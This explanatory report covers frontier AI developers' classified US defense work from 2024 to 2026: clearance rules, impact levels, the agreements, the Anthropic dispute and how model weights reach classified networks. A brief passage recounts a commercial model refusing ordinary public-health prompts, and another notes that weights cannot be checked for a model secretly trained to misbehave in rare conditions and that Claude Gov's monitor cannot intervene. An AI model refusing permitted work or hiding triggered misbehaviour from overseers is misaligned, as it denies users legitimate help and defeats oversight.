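# Frontier AI developers in classified US government work since 2024, and what its security rules cover

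## What makes a company's government work classified?

Since 2024, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (part of SpaceX since 2026), have signed agreements with US defense and intelligence agencies. Versions of their models now run on networks that carry government secrets, which only people with security clearances may use. But a model is a large file that can be copied. One copy can sit on the classified network, behind the government's controls, while another serves the public from a commercial data center outside those controls. The fact that a company does classified work is therefore little evidence of how well the model itself is guarded.

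### Levels, compartments and clearances

Classified information is information that a government official has formally decided to protect from disclosure in the interest of national security, and has marked accordingly. President Obama set the current rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), though nuclear weapons data also come under the Atomic Energy Act. The three levels depend on the harm that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials who hold the power by designation or delegation can make the original decision to classify, so a company cannot classify its own product, even if it believes the product is dangerous.

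Compartments further restrict who can read classified information without adding a fourth classification level. Sensitive compartmented information is classified intelligence about, or derived from, sources, methods or analytical processes. The Director of National Intelligence runs formal systems that control access to it. Special access programs similarly restrict access to other particularly sensitive classified information. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance may therefore lack permission to open a particular Top Secret file.

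People use the word "clearance" for several different things. The current definitions are in *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A person's clearance is a finding that he or she is eligible to see classified information up to some level. To see a particular item, the person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for the work, as judged by someone who already holds it. A company's clearance, or facility clearance, is a finding that the company is eligible for access up to some level. Despite its name, a facility clearance does not allow the company to keep classified material on its premises, which requires a separate safeguarding approval.

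Approval of a network or cloud service covers the computers and how people run them. For cloud services that the Department of Defense uses, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the terms in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). DISA gives a provisional authorization to a specific service, not to the company that sells it. The official responsible for a military system must then accept the remaining risk before anyone uses the service for that system.

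Suppose an AI developer sends an engineer to a military base to repair a model on a Secret network, where she will see Secret data. She needs a personal clearance, her employer needs a facility clearance, and the network needs its own approval. The government can grant all three without looking at the servers on which her employer trained the model.

### How a contractor comes to see secrets

The National Industrial Security Program governs how private contractors protect classified information. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence each oversee the program for their own contractors. The program's rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, which appears in the eCFR as part 117 of title 32. The July 2026 text still lists Executive Order 13526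 among its legal authorities.

The process starts with a government need. Under the eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, has to sponsor it. Sponsorship can come as early as the bidding, if bidders need classified information to compete. The overseeing agency then examines the company, including its ownership and senior officials, and decides whether it is eligible. In the contract, the government states what classified access the work requires and how the information must be protected. Defense agencies use DD Form 254 for this.

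A company's government work is classified if it is done under a classified contract, which is any contract, license, agreement or grant that the contractor cannot perform without access to classified information. The contract document itself may be entirely unclassified. The definition does not depend on how powerful the product is or where it is used. If government staff install and run a supplier's software themselves, the supplier may therefore need no access to classified information, even if the software runs only on a Secret network. An AI developer that sends engineers to maintain a model on that network, among the users' data, is more likely to need access.

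The rules also bar a contractor from using its facility clearance for advertising or promotion, although it may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. Outsiders therefore cannot treat a company's silence about its clearance as evidence that it lacks one.

### Impact levels, and the undefined Level 7

Announcements about AI on military networks usually refer to "impact levels", a separate scale from Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. An impact level is the Department of Defense's grade for a cloud service, based on how sensitive the data are and how much harm would follow if someone stole them, altered them or made them unavailable. DISA uses four levels, which are not numbered consecutively. The table also includes the level that the department has since named in public.

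| Impact level | Data the service may hold | Customers and connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and other unclassified information of low sensitivity | Government, business and the public may share it, over the internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, including data in direct support of military operations | Mainly government bodies and the contractors that support them |
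| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | Federal bodies and contractors that run systems for them |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal bodies and contractors that run Secret systems for the department, over SIPRNet (its Secret network) or other approved circuits |
| 7 | No definition in DISA's January 2025 guide | Not stated |

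Two of the rows mention controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Information in a company's own systems counts only if it came from an agency or the company created or holds it for an agency.

When a commercial provider runs a Level 6 cloud service at its own site, the site falls under the National Industrial Security Program as well as the cloud approval rules. The whole infrastructure must be dedicated and separate from the provider's other systems. Even so, DISA expects it to be "an exact or close copy" of what the provider sells commercially. Cloud companies were thus building the same design twice, once under the classified rules and once outside them, and the AI developers have followed the same pattern.

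Level 7 is less clearly defined. In May 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, to deploy AI in its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments". The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, explains neither term. DISA's January 2025 guide stops at Secret. Missions above Secret follow other policies, and DISA notes that the intelligence agencies offer their own approved cloud services at those levels. An earlier edition of the guide had a section on clouds for information above Secret, titled "Beyond Level 6". DISA removed it in 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016).

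No public document of the department appears to define Level 7, so an outsider cannot tell whether it includes compartmented intelligence or which security controls a service must meet to qualify. Breaking Defense (2026) called Level 7 "semi-official", and PYMNTS, citing Reuters, described the two environments as secret and top-secret. That description is an inference, though a natural one, since Level 6 goes only up to Secret. The announcement is also weaker evidence of working systems than it looks, because a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details.

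### Weights, training, fine-tuning and inference

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model has learned. To produce an answer, a computer does arithmetic with these numbers and the user's text. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, or two terabytes at two bytes each. One trillion is a round figure for illustration, as developers often do not publish the size of their leading models. A one-terabyte file fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in a little over two hours. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model without asking its developer.

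Training produces the weights. The developer's computers process an enormous quantity of text, computer code and images. For text, they predict each next fragment, compare the prediction with what actually comes next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later stages reward answers that human or automated graders prefer. Training a leading model can occupy many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, normally in commercial data centers and before any agency has installed the model. The finished file contains most of the value of that effort, but the code, the choice of data and the engineers' knowledge of what works could be stolen separately and would help a rival build the next model.

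Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. A developer can use it to make a government variant that handles material such as intelligence reports better than the base model does. Not every variant needs fine-tuning, because changing a model's standing instructions or the filters around it also alters its behavior. Fine-tuning matters for secrecy because models can memorize parts of their training data. If the examples were classified, the new weights might hold traces of them, and under the federal definitions, anyone who restates classified information in a new form must carry over its classification. The fine-tuned file could therefore become classified, while the base model would remain unclassified.

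Inference means running a finished model. The computer passes a user's question through the model's weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. If an officer puts a Secret document into a model on a Secret network, its contents end up in the conversation and any logs the system keeps. They don't enter the weights unless someone later trains the model on those logs. The same is true when the model searches classified files before answering. An agency can in principle use a commercial model on secrets for years without any secret information reaching the developer.

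### Three kinds of government use

The Pentagon's use of AI includes at least three kinds of activity under different rules, though news reports tend to treat it as one. Much of it is unclassified office work, such as drafting a memo or summarizing a public report. Another part involves controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files or technical data with legal limits on their distribution. This material can be serious, since Level 4 allows data that directly supports military operations. The use is classified only when the material itself is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and the industrial security program applies only in that case, to the contractors who must see the material.

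GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for its staff, is chiefly an example of unclassified use. Its usage could be mistaken for classified work because the May 2026 announcement about classified networks also included the portal's figures of more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in five months. In August 2026, after months of security testing, the department approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

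Unclassified work on the portal can still be sensitive, however. According to Fudan University, a department press release of January 12 described the portal as giving access to frontier models at Impact Level 5 "and above". Level 5 admits controlled unclassified information, and the words "and above" leave room for classified versions. The usage figures do not separate office work from sensitive work or from any use of classified versions. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something new that meets the standard for classification. An assistant that gathers facts from many documents is well suited to producing such compilations, and its user may not notice when one meets that standard.

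## Which agreements have the AI developers made since 2024?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first advanced AI company to have its tools used in government agencies that do classified work. Government and military staff have used them since 2024, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, an October 2026 BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. The BBC did not name the first agencies. The military used Claude largely through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, which the data firm Palantir operates. Analysts used Maven to find satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. The other frontier developers made agreements for classified work only in 2026.

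### The four awards of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contract awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the department may spend under an award, so the four awards could cost up to $800 million in total, but a company may receive far less than $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. Doug Matty, who then headed the office, said commercial AI would serve warfighting, intelligence, business and administrative systems.

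The office did not state a classification level for the awards, so they are not evidence that all four companies had models on classified networks in 2025. Later reporting suggests that only Anthropic did. The department already had access to commercial models before the awards. The same announcement described an Army service, run on Ask Sage's software, that gave senior headquarters and the combatant commands a choice of models, and it listed Maven among the data platforms with models built in. The awards let the department also work directly with the companies that train the models.

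### The classified agreements of 2026

By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing developers to put their models on classified networks without the usual restrictions on users (Shah, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, Reuters, 2026). Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. While that dispute was still open, xAI signed an agreement to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems. A defense official confirmed the agreement to Axios, which reported it on February 23 (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026).

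Axios also reported that Claude had until then been the only model on the systems used for the military's most sensitive intelligence, weapons and battlefield work. TechSpot, a technology news site, later called Claude one of the few models in classified settings. A remark by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's technology chief, supports Axios's claim. He said in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and called this a mistake.

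On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its contracts and systems. Late that day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to deploy his company's models on the Defense Department's classified network, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026).

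When OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon was announced on February 27, the two sides had apparently not yet signed a formal contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment with the company's own safety systems in place and its own cleared staff involved. OpenAI then had to amend the agreement, so the text that now binds the two sides is later than the announcement. Altman conceded that he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

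Google signed two months later, on April 27, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company amended its existing contract with the Pentagon. The amendment includes access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's models.

The Information, a technology publication, reported that the department may use the models for "any lawful government purpose" and that Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. Shah noted that Reuters could not verify this. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that an official in Michael's office confirmed the agreement contains "lawful use" language, so the lawful-use term has better support than the veto term.

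On May 1 the department announced agreements for Impact Levels 6 and 7 with seven companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but their roles differ. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google train leading models and keep the weights private. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the secure clouds on which models run, though TechSpot noted that they build models too. Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, which are open. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so theft of its weights is hardly a concern. Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, also works on open models but had not released one when it made the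 agreement.

The May agreements expanded preliminary ones with OpenAI and SpaceX. The department's spokesperson had said that some companies were still settling details, so TechSpot overstated the progress when it wrote that the Pentagon had "finalized" all the agreements. The department gave no dates for when the models would become available. Oracle (2026) published its own release the same day, closely following the department's wording.

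Michael gave firmer evidence of actual use in September, when he compared models that military users of Maven had tried. He said they preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported these remarks in an account of the military's classified systems, so OpenAI's and xAI's models had probably reached classified users by then. Michael mentioned Google's Gemini only as an example of a model that might have fallen behind.

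### ChatGPT and Grok join the unclassified portal

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Gemini. Officials planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude.

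For almost nine months, Gemini was the only AI model family on the portal. The department added two newer versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, on April 27 (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). Google signed its classified agreement the same day. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to follow in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). By then the portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), up from the 1.3 million the department reported at the start of May. ChatGPT went live on August 31, nearly two months late, and Grok was added the same day. Both are cleared for Impact Level 5.

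OpenAI and xAI made agreements for classified systems six months before their models appeared on the unclassified portal, while Google had models on the portal for more than four months before it made a classified agreement. Whether a developer's models are on the portal is therefore poor evidence of whether it does classified work.

The number of users is also a weak guide to what they can do on the portal. By the department's count, staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on it by May. But in September an official with access told Vincent about being unable to build agents there, and said that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official, who was anonymous, may lack features that colleagues have, but the account is a reason not to treat the user count as a measure of dependence.

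### Moving classified work off Claude

Hegseth's February order gave the department six months, until late August, to stop using Anthropic's products. The day after the order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so the military had to replace Claude while using it in a war. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products being used in the Iran operations (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

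The work was not finished by the deadline. On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael did not explain, in the remarks Vincent quoted, whether the percentage counted users, systems or tasks. On October 5, more than five weeks after the deadline, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson gave the same statement to the trade publication MeriTalk, which published it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

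Michael said that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago", but former defense officials and contractors told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before the October statement, for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Several said that its intelligence use had included Maven. Both accounts can be true if Maven moved early and other systems moved later. But Michael had a reason to make the change look easy, and the department made its statement only after the BBC had asked about continuing use. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are not "plug and play".

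The department may not have stopped entirely, despite the October statement. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a secondhand account, reports that a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses. That answer is narrower than "ceased the use" and leaves open some use outside those categories.

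The legal bar also remains in place. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation on September 25. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

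### The agreements by company

The table shows the status of the agreements as of late November 2026. "Classified" refers to the networks an agreement covers, which may include some where the model does not yet run.

| Company | Customer | Route | Classified or not | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Department of Defense; reportedly the National Security Agency | Palantir's Maven; July 2025 award with a $200 million ceiling | Classified; never joined GenAI.mil | Department said on October 5 that it had stopped using the products; designation in force |
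| OpenAI | Department of Defense | July 2025 award with a $200 million ceiling; classified agreement announced February 27, 2026, and enlarged by May 1; GenAI.mil | Both | Maven users had tried ChatGPT by September; on GenAI.mil since August 31 |
| Google | Department of Defense | July 2025 award with a $200 million ceiling; contract amendment for classified work signed April 27, 2026; May 1 announcement; GenAI.mil | Both | On GenAI.mil since December 2025; no published start date for classified use |
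| xAI (SpaceX) | Department of Defense | July 2025 award with a $200 million ceiling; classified agreement reported February 23, 2026, and enlarged by May 1; GenAI.mil | Both | Maven users had tried Grok by September; on GenAI.mil since August 31 |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Department of Defense | May 1 announcement; chiefly cloud services on which models run | Classified | Agreements announced without start dates or payments |
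| Nvidia, Reflection | Department of Defense | May 1 announcement; open models | Classified | Agreements announced without start dates or payments; Reflection had released no model by then |

### Intelligence agencies as customers

These announcements reveal much less about the intelligence agencies than about the military. The department's May release lists intelligence as one of three purposes, along with warfighting and enterprise operations, but neither it nor the July 2025 announcement names an intelligence agency.

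The clearest named case is the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications. In May, Breaking Defense wrote that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, a not-yet-public Anthropic model with strong abilities in cyber operations, despite the administration's ban. That account relies on other reports, not on a contract or official confirmation. Michael did tell CNBC the same month that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle, because the model could find and repair software weaknesses. The BBC's sources also said that Pentagon employees had used Mythos models throughout the dispute.

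By contrast, OpenAI's agreement excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which need a separate contract to use its models, according to CDO Magazine's (2026) summary of the company's own account. An agreement with the "Department of War" therefore does not necessarily cover every agency within it. The undefined term "Impact Level 7" is not evidence of an intelligence customer either.

### What the department and the companies wanted

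The department's main aim in 2026 was to have several suppliers. On the day of the May announcement, Michael said on CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and added that the one partner had not wanted to work on the department's terms. In September he argued that the lead among AI models can change every month, or even every week, so a military tied to one supplier may end up with an inferior product even if the two have no dispute. The War Department promised in its May release to avoid "vendor lock", which is dependence on a supplier that has become too costly to replace. The slow removal of Claude is fair evidence that this risk was real.

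Having more suppliers also gave the department more bargaining power. Warren (2026), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth, cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard. Anthropic had not accepted it by late November.

The other aim was speed. In 2025 the office that made the four awards used its own purchasing authority and presented this as proof that the department could buy as fast as the technology advanced. Getting the products onto classified networks has been slower. On October 27, 2026, almost six months after the May announcement, Michael ordered an advisory board to study how commercial AI and cloud providers can get approval, network access and accounts there, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The board will also consider whether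 one security approval could serve several parts of the department. The May agreements probably had not resolved these access problems, since Michael still ordered the study.

Revenue is the companies' obvious motive and the hardest to measure. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions from Noury, a Military Times reporter, about the financial terms of the May agreements, and Breaking Defense could not establish whether the Pentagon was paying the companies anything. The 2025 ceilings are the only public amounts, and they are small for businesses of this size. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about ten thousand times the ceiling on its award. Market value is not the same as contract income, but an award of that size can hardly explain why the companies compete for this work.

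A developer's sales to government contractors may be worth more than its direct government contracts. A supply-chain-risk designation also affects the many contractors, and those that rely on Claude now face legal risk and disruption, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A developer that stays on good terms with the department also keeps those customers.

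The companies present their agreements as public service and as a way to help set the rules. OpenAI argued that its contract had better safeguards than Anthropic's original one, and hoped that other developers would consider the same terms. Google's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was proud to support national security, and gave logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of infrastructure as examples. A spokeswoman for Reflection described its agreement as a precedent for how AI developers could work across the government.

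More than 600 Google employees rejected this reasoning. On the day the company signed, they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses on classified networks "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They disagree with management partly about whether a supplier can see and limit what happens on a classified network. If it can, taking part may give it influence, but otherwise its stated principles have little effect there.

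### Senator Warren's complaint

Outsiders cannot answer that question from the agreements because the department has not published them. Warren complained in a letter of July 6, 2026, that Congress had not received them either, although she had already asked in March. She wrote that the department had disclosed nothing about the breadth or substance of the May contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use" on classified systems.

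The public record largely supports this part of Warren's complaint, although she is a critic of the administration and the letter also attacks the war in Iran. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from OpenAI's own account, Google's spokesperson and unnamed sources. The department published a list of companies, two impact levels and a statement of purpose.

She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, including changes proposed during negotiations, and for answers by July 20, unclassified as far as practicable. Several of her questions were about whether the department treated the companies alike. She asked whether any of the eight had received narrower terms than the department offered Anthropic in February, whether OpenAI's February wording was still in effect in May, and how xAI's February agreement differed from the later ones. She also asked why the department chose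 Reflection, which had not released a model, and whether any official had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr.

Most of the other questions are about how the models are used: autonomous weapons, target selection, surveillance of Americans, and how the department tests one model against another. None of the ten is about how the companies protect the weights of the models they supply.

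## How does a commercial model get onto a classified network?

Someone copies the model's weights and the software that runs them onto computers the government has approved for classified information. The copy then works without the developer's servers.

Every security approval has an authorization boundary, which is the line around the computers, software and people that the approval covers. The table shows how one model is brought inside that boundary. Public sources describe only parts of this process, so some rows are inferred from the security rules rather than drawn from a documented case.

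| Step | Who holds the weights | Authorization boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, on its own or rented servers | Commercial systems, outside any classified boundary |
| Adaptation into a government variant | The developer | The same, unless the developer trains on classified examples, which requires an approved system |
| Packing and checking | The developer, then the staff who receive the package | Commercial systems until the receiving side accepts the package |
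| Transfer | The developer keeps the original while a courier or controlled link moves a copy | The copy is between the commercial and classified boundaries |
| Installation | The operator of the classified computers holds the copy | The classified cloud service or machine |
| Connection to the user's software | The same operator | The cloud service or machine, plus the system that sends it requests |
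| Use | The same operator | The same, and prompts and answers stay inside |
| Replacement | The same operator, which may hold the old and new versions together for a time | The new version crosses the line as the old one did |

### Making a government variant

A developer can adapt its base model for government customers but doesn't have to. When OpenAI put its o3 model on a government supercomputer in 2025, the laboratory that owned the machine called the model by its commercial name and mentioned no special version.

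Anthropic has a variant of Claude called Claude Gov. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists four differences from the ordinary Claude. Claude Gov refuses less often when a user gives it classified information, and it is better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, using languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting complex cybersecurity data. Anthropic gave no test results for any of these, so outsiders cannot tell how large the differences are.

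Refusals matter because much of an intelligence office's daily work carries classification markings, and a commercial model may reasonably take a document marked Secret for a leak and decline to summarize it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a similar problem in unclassified work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix this. Public health agencies routinely ask questions about dangerous diseases that could be alarming from a stranger.

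A developer can reduce a model's refusals without seeing classified material, either by fine-tuning the model on invented reports with realistic markings or by changing its standing instructions. Anthropic says it built Claude Gov from customer feedback, which may have consisted only of descriptions of what went wrong.

By January 2026, the usage policy for the department's work also had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy, though it kept the two limits that Anthropic later refused to drop. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the district court.

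The Department of Defense began using Claude Gov in March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced it. The company said only that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had it. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), a Nextgov/FCW article, cites a person familiar with the product as saying that it could run in top-secret environments. Anthropic at first limited access to people who work in classified environments, but in August 2025 it announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Using Claude Gov therefore doesn't in itself show that someone is working with classified information.

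The other three developers' best-known government versions are on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal. OpenAI's is ChatGPT Mil. According to the department's announcement, which Vincent quoted, it offers "a familiar commercial experience" built around chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a recurring task, and someone familiar with the work at OpenAI gave travel forms as an example. These descriptions cover the features and the secure setting but not whether OpenAI changed the weights.

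| Developer | Government offering | Described differences or features | Classified use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Gov | Fewer refusals; better with defense documents, languages and cyber data; looser usage policy | Ran on the Defense Department's classified networks; the department said in October 2026 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Mil, and separate classified deployments | ChatGPT Mil opened with core features, and more are to follow | ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified work; o3 was on a classified supercomputer by August 2025; Maven users had tried ChatGPT by September 2026 |
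| Google | Gemini for Government | Cleared for sensitive unclassified data at Impact Level 5 | Agreement covers classified networks; no published start date |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Grok, which Vincent attributes to "Starshield AI" | Cleared for sensitive unclassified data at Impact Level 5 | Maven users had tried Grok by September 2026 |

A product's name does not reliably show which approvals it has. The ChatGPT that Maven users tried on classified systems may not have been ChatGPT Mil. In June 2025, Claude gained authorization for Impact Levels 4 and 5 and for the "High" level of FedRAMP, the government-wide program that approves cloud services. These authorizations cover only unclassified work, but Claude was already running on classified networks under other approvals.

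### Packing, checking and carrying the weights

A commercial AI service includes the model's weights and software that divides the model among many chips, queues users' requests, filters some of them and perhaps searches the web. A network with no internet connection cannot use the software running in the developer's data center, so the developer must deliver that software along with the model or leave it out.

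Some safety measures are easier to move to a classified network than others. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, and the results of this training are in the weights, so they move with the model. The commercial Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. According to the district court, Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is a contract that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

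The recipient has to check that the package is intact and safe to run. Checking that it is intact is fairly easy. The developer computes a checksum, a short code derived from the whole file, and the recipient computes it again after the transfer. If even one digit of the weights has changed, the two codes will almost certainly differ. Security staff can also scan the accompanying software for malicious code.

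Weights are much harder to inspect, because they contain no readable instructions. A checksum can confirm that the file matches the developer's original, but not whether someone trained the model to misbehave in a rare situation. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That helped Anthropic, but it also means that every supplier's models have this problem. The practical check is to test the model's behavior. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that the Pentagon can test models before deployment, according to Axios's *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). That doesn't show that the Pentagon tests them thoroughly, and even a thorough test can miss behavior that appears only in unusual conditions.

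The copy can then travel on encrypted drives or through a controlled link that lets approved files in and nothing out. Once someone connects a drive to a classified computer, security staff normally treat the drive as classified and keep it.

During the transfer, the developer worries that someone could steal the model, its most valuable property, while the government worries that someone could alter a model it is about to rely on. Government secrets are not yet at risk if the model has never handled any.

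### Where the copy runs

A cloud provider can install the model in a classified region, a group of data centers that it reserves for secret work. Amazon and Microsoft operate such regions. The provider holds the weights, and agencies with accounts send requests to the model much as commercial customers do.

Claude appears to have reached the Pentagon this way. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business, said in a court filing that nobody at the company could log into the department's systems to change a running model. According to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), any update would need approval from the government and the cloud provider. LLMBase took the provider to be Amazon Web Services, although the filing did not name it. LLMBase's account is secondhand, but the court later found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor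 access, which supports Ramasamy's claim.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, has also turned to Amazon. It authorized its first cloud environment for secret data and for restricted data, which is nuclear weapons information, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Brandon Williams, the agency's head, argued that the government could no longer take five to seven years over a purchase, and that "everything basically keeps pace with industry in the cloud". He was speaking at an Amazon conference, but his reasoning is sound up to a point. A cloud provider can replace chips and add models without a new government machine each time, though approving the cloud does not make any particular model available on it.

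Microsoft's part in OpenAI's classified work is less clear. In 2025, OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for AI computing infrastructure, but the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement did not match models with clouds, so it does not show which of OpenAI's models run in Microsoft's classified regions.

Google Distributed Cloud is another option. Google supplies the hardware and software, and the customer installs them in its own building, where the system can run with no connection to the internet or to Google. The model weights are then on the customer's premises, inside the boundary its security officials have approved. This suits a site that cannot rely on a distant data center, but the customer is limited to the computing power it has installed. Google's Pentagon agreement provides API access to Gemini, but that does not show whether Gemini runs on local hardware or in a cloud region,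 because software can call an API on either.

Most users reach the model through other software that an integrator has built it into, as Palantir did with Claude in Maven. Anthropic said in 2025 that its work with Palantir had brought Claude into "mission workflows on classified networks". Maven still needs computers to run the model, so an integrator's platform is usually added on top of one of the other routes.

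The extra layer also changes the contracts. As operators of the platforms, Anthropic's partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for the department's work. An analyst could depend on a developer for the model, a cloud company for the computers and Palantir for the application, each with its own contract.

### How OpenAI's weights reached Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran the model on its own supercomputer, Venado. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) that it would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" there. The o-series models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

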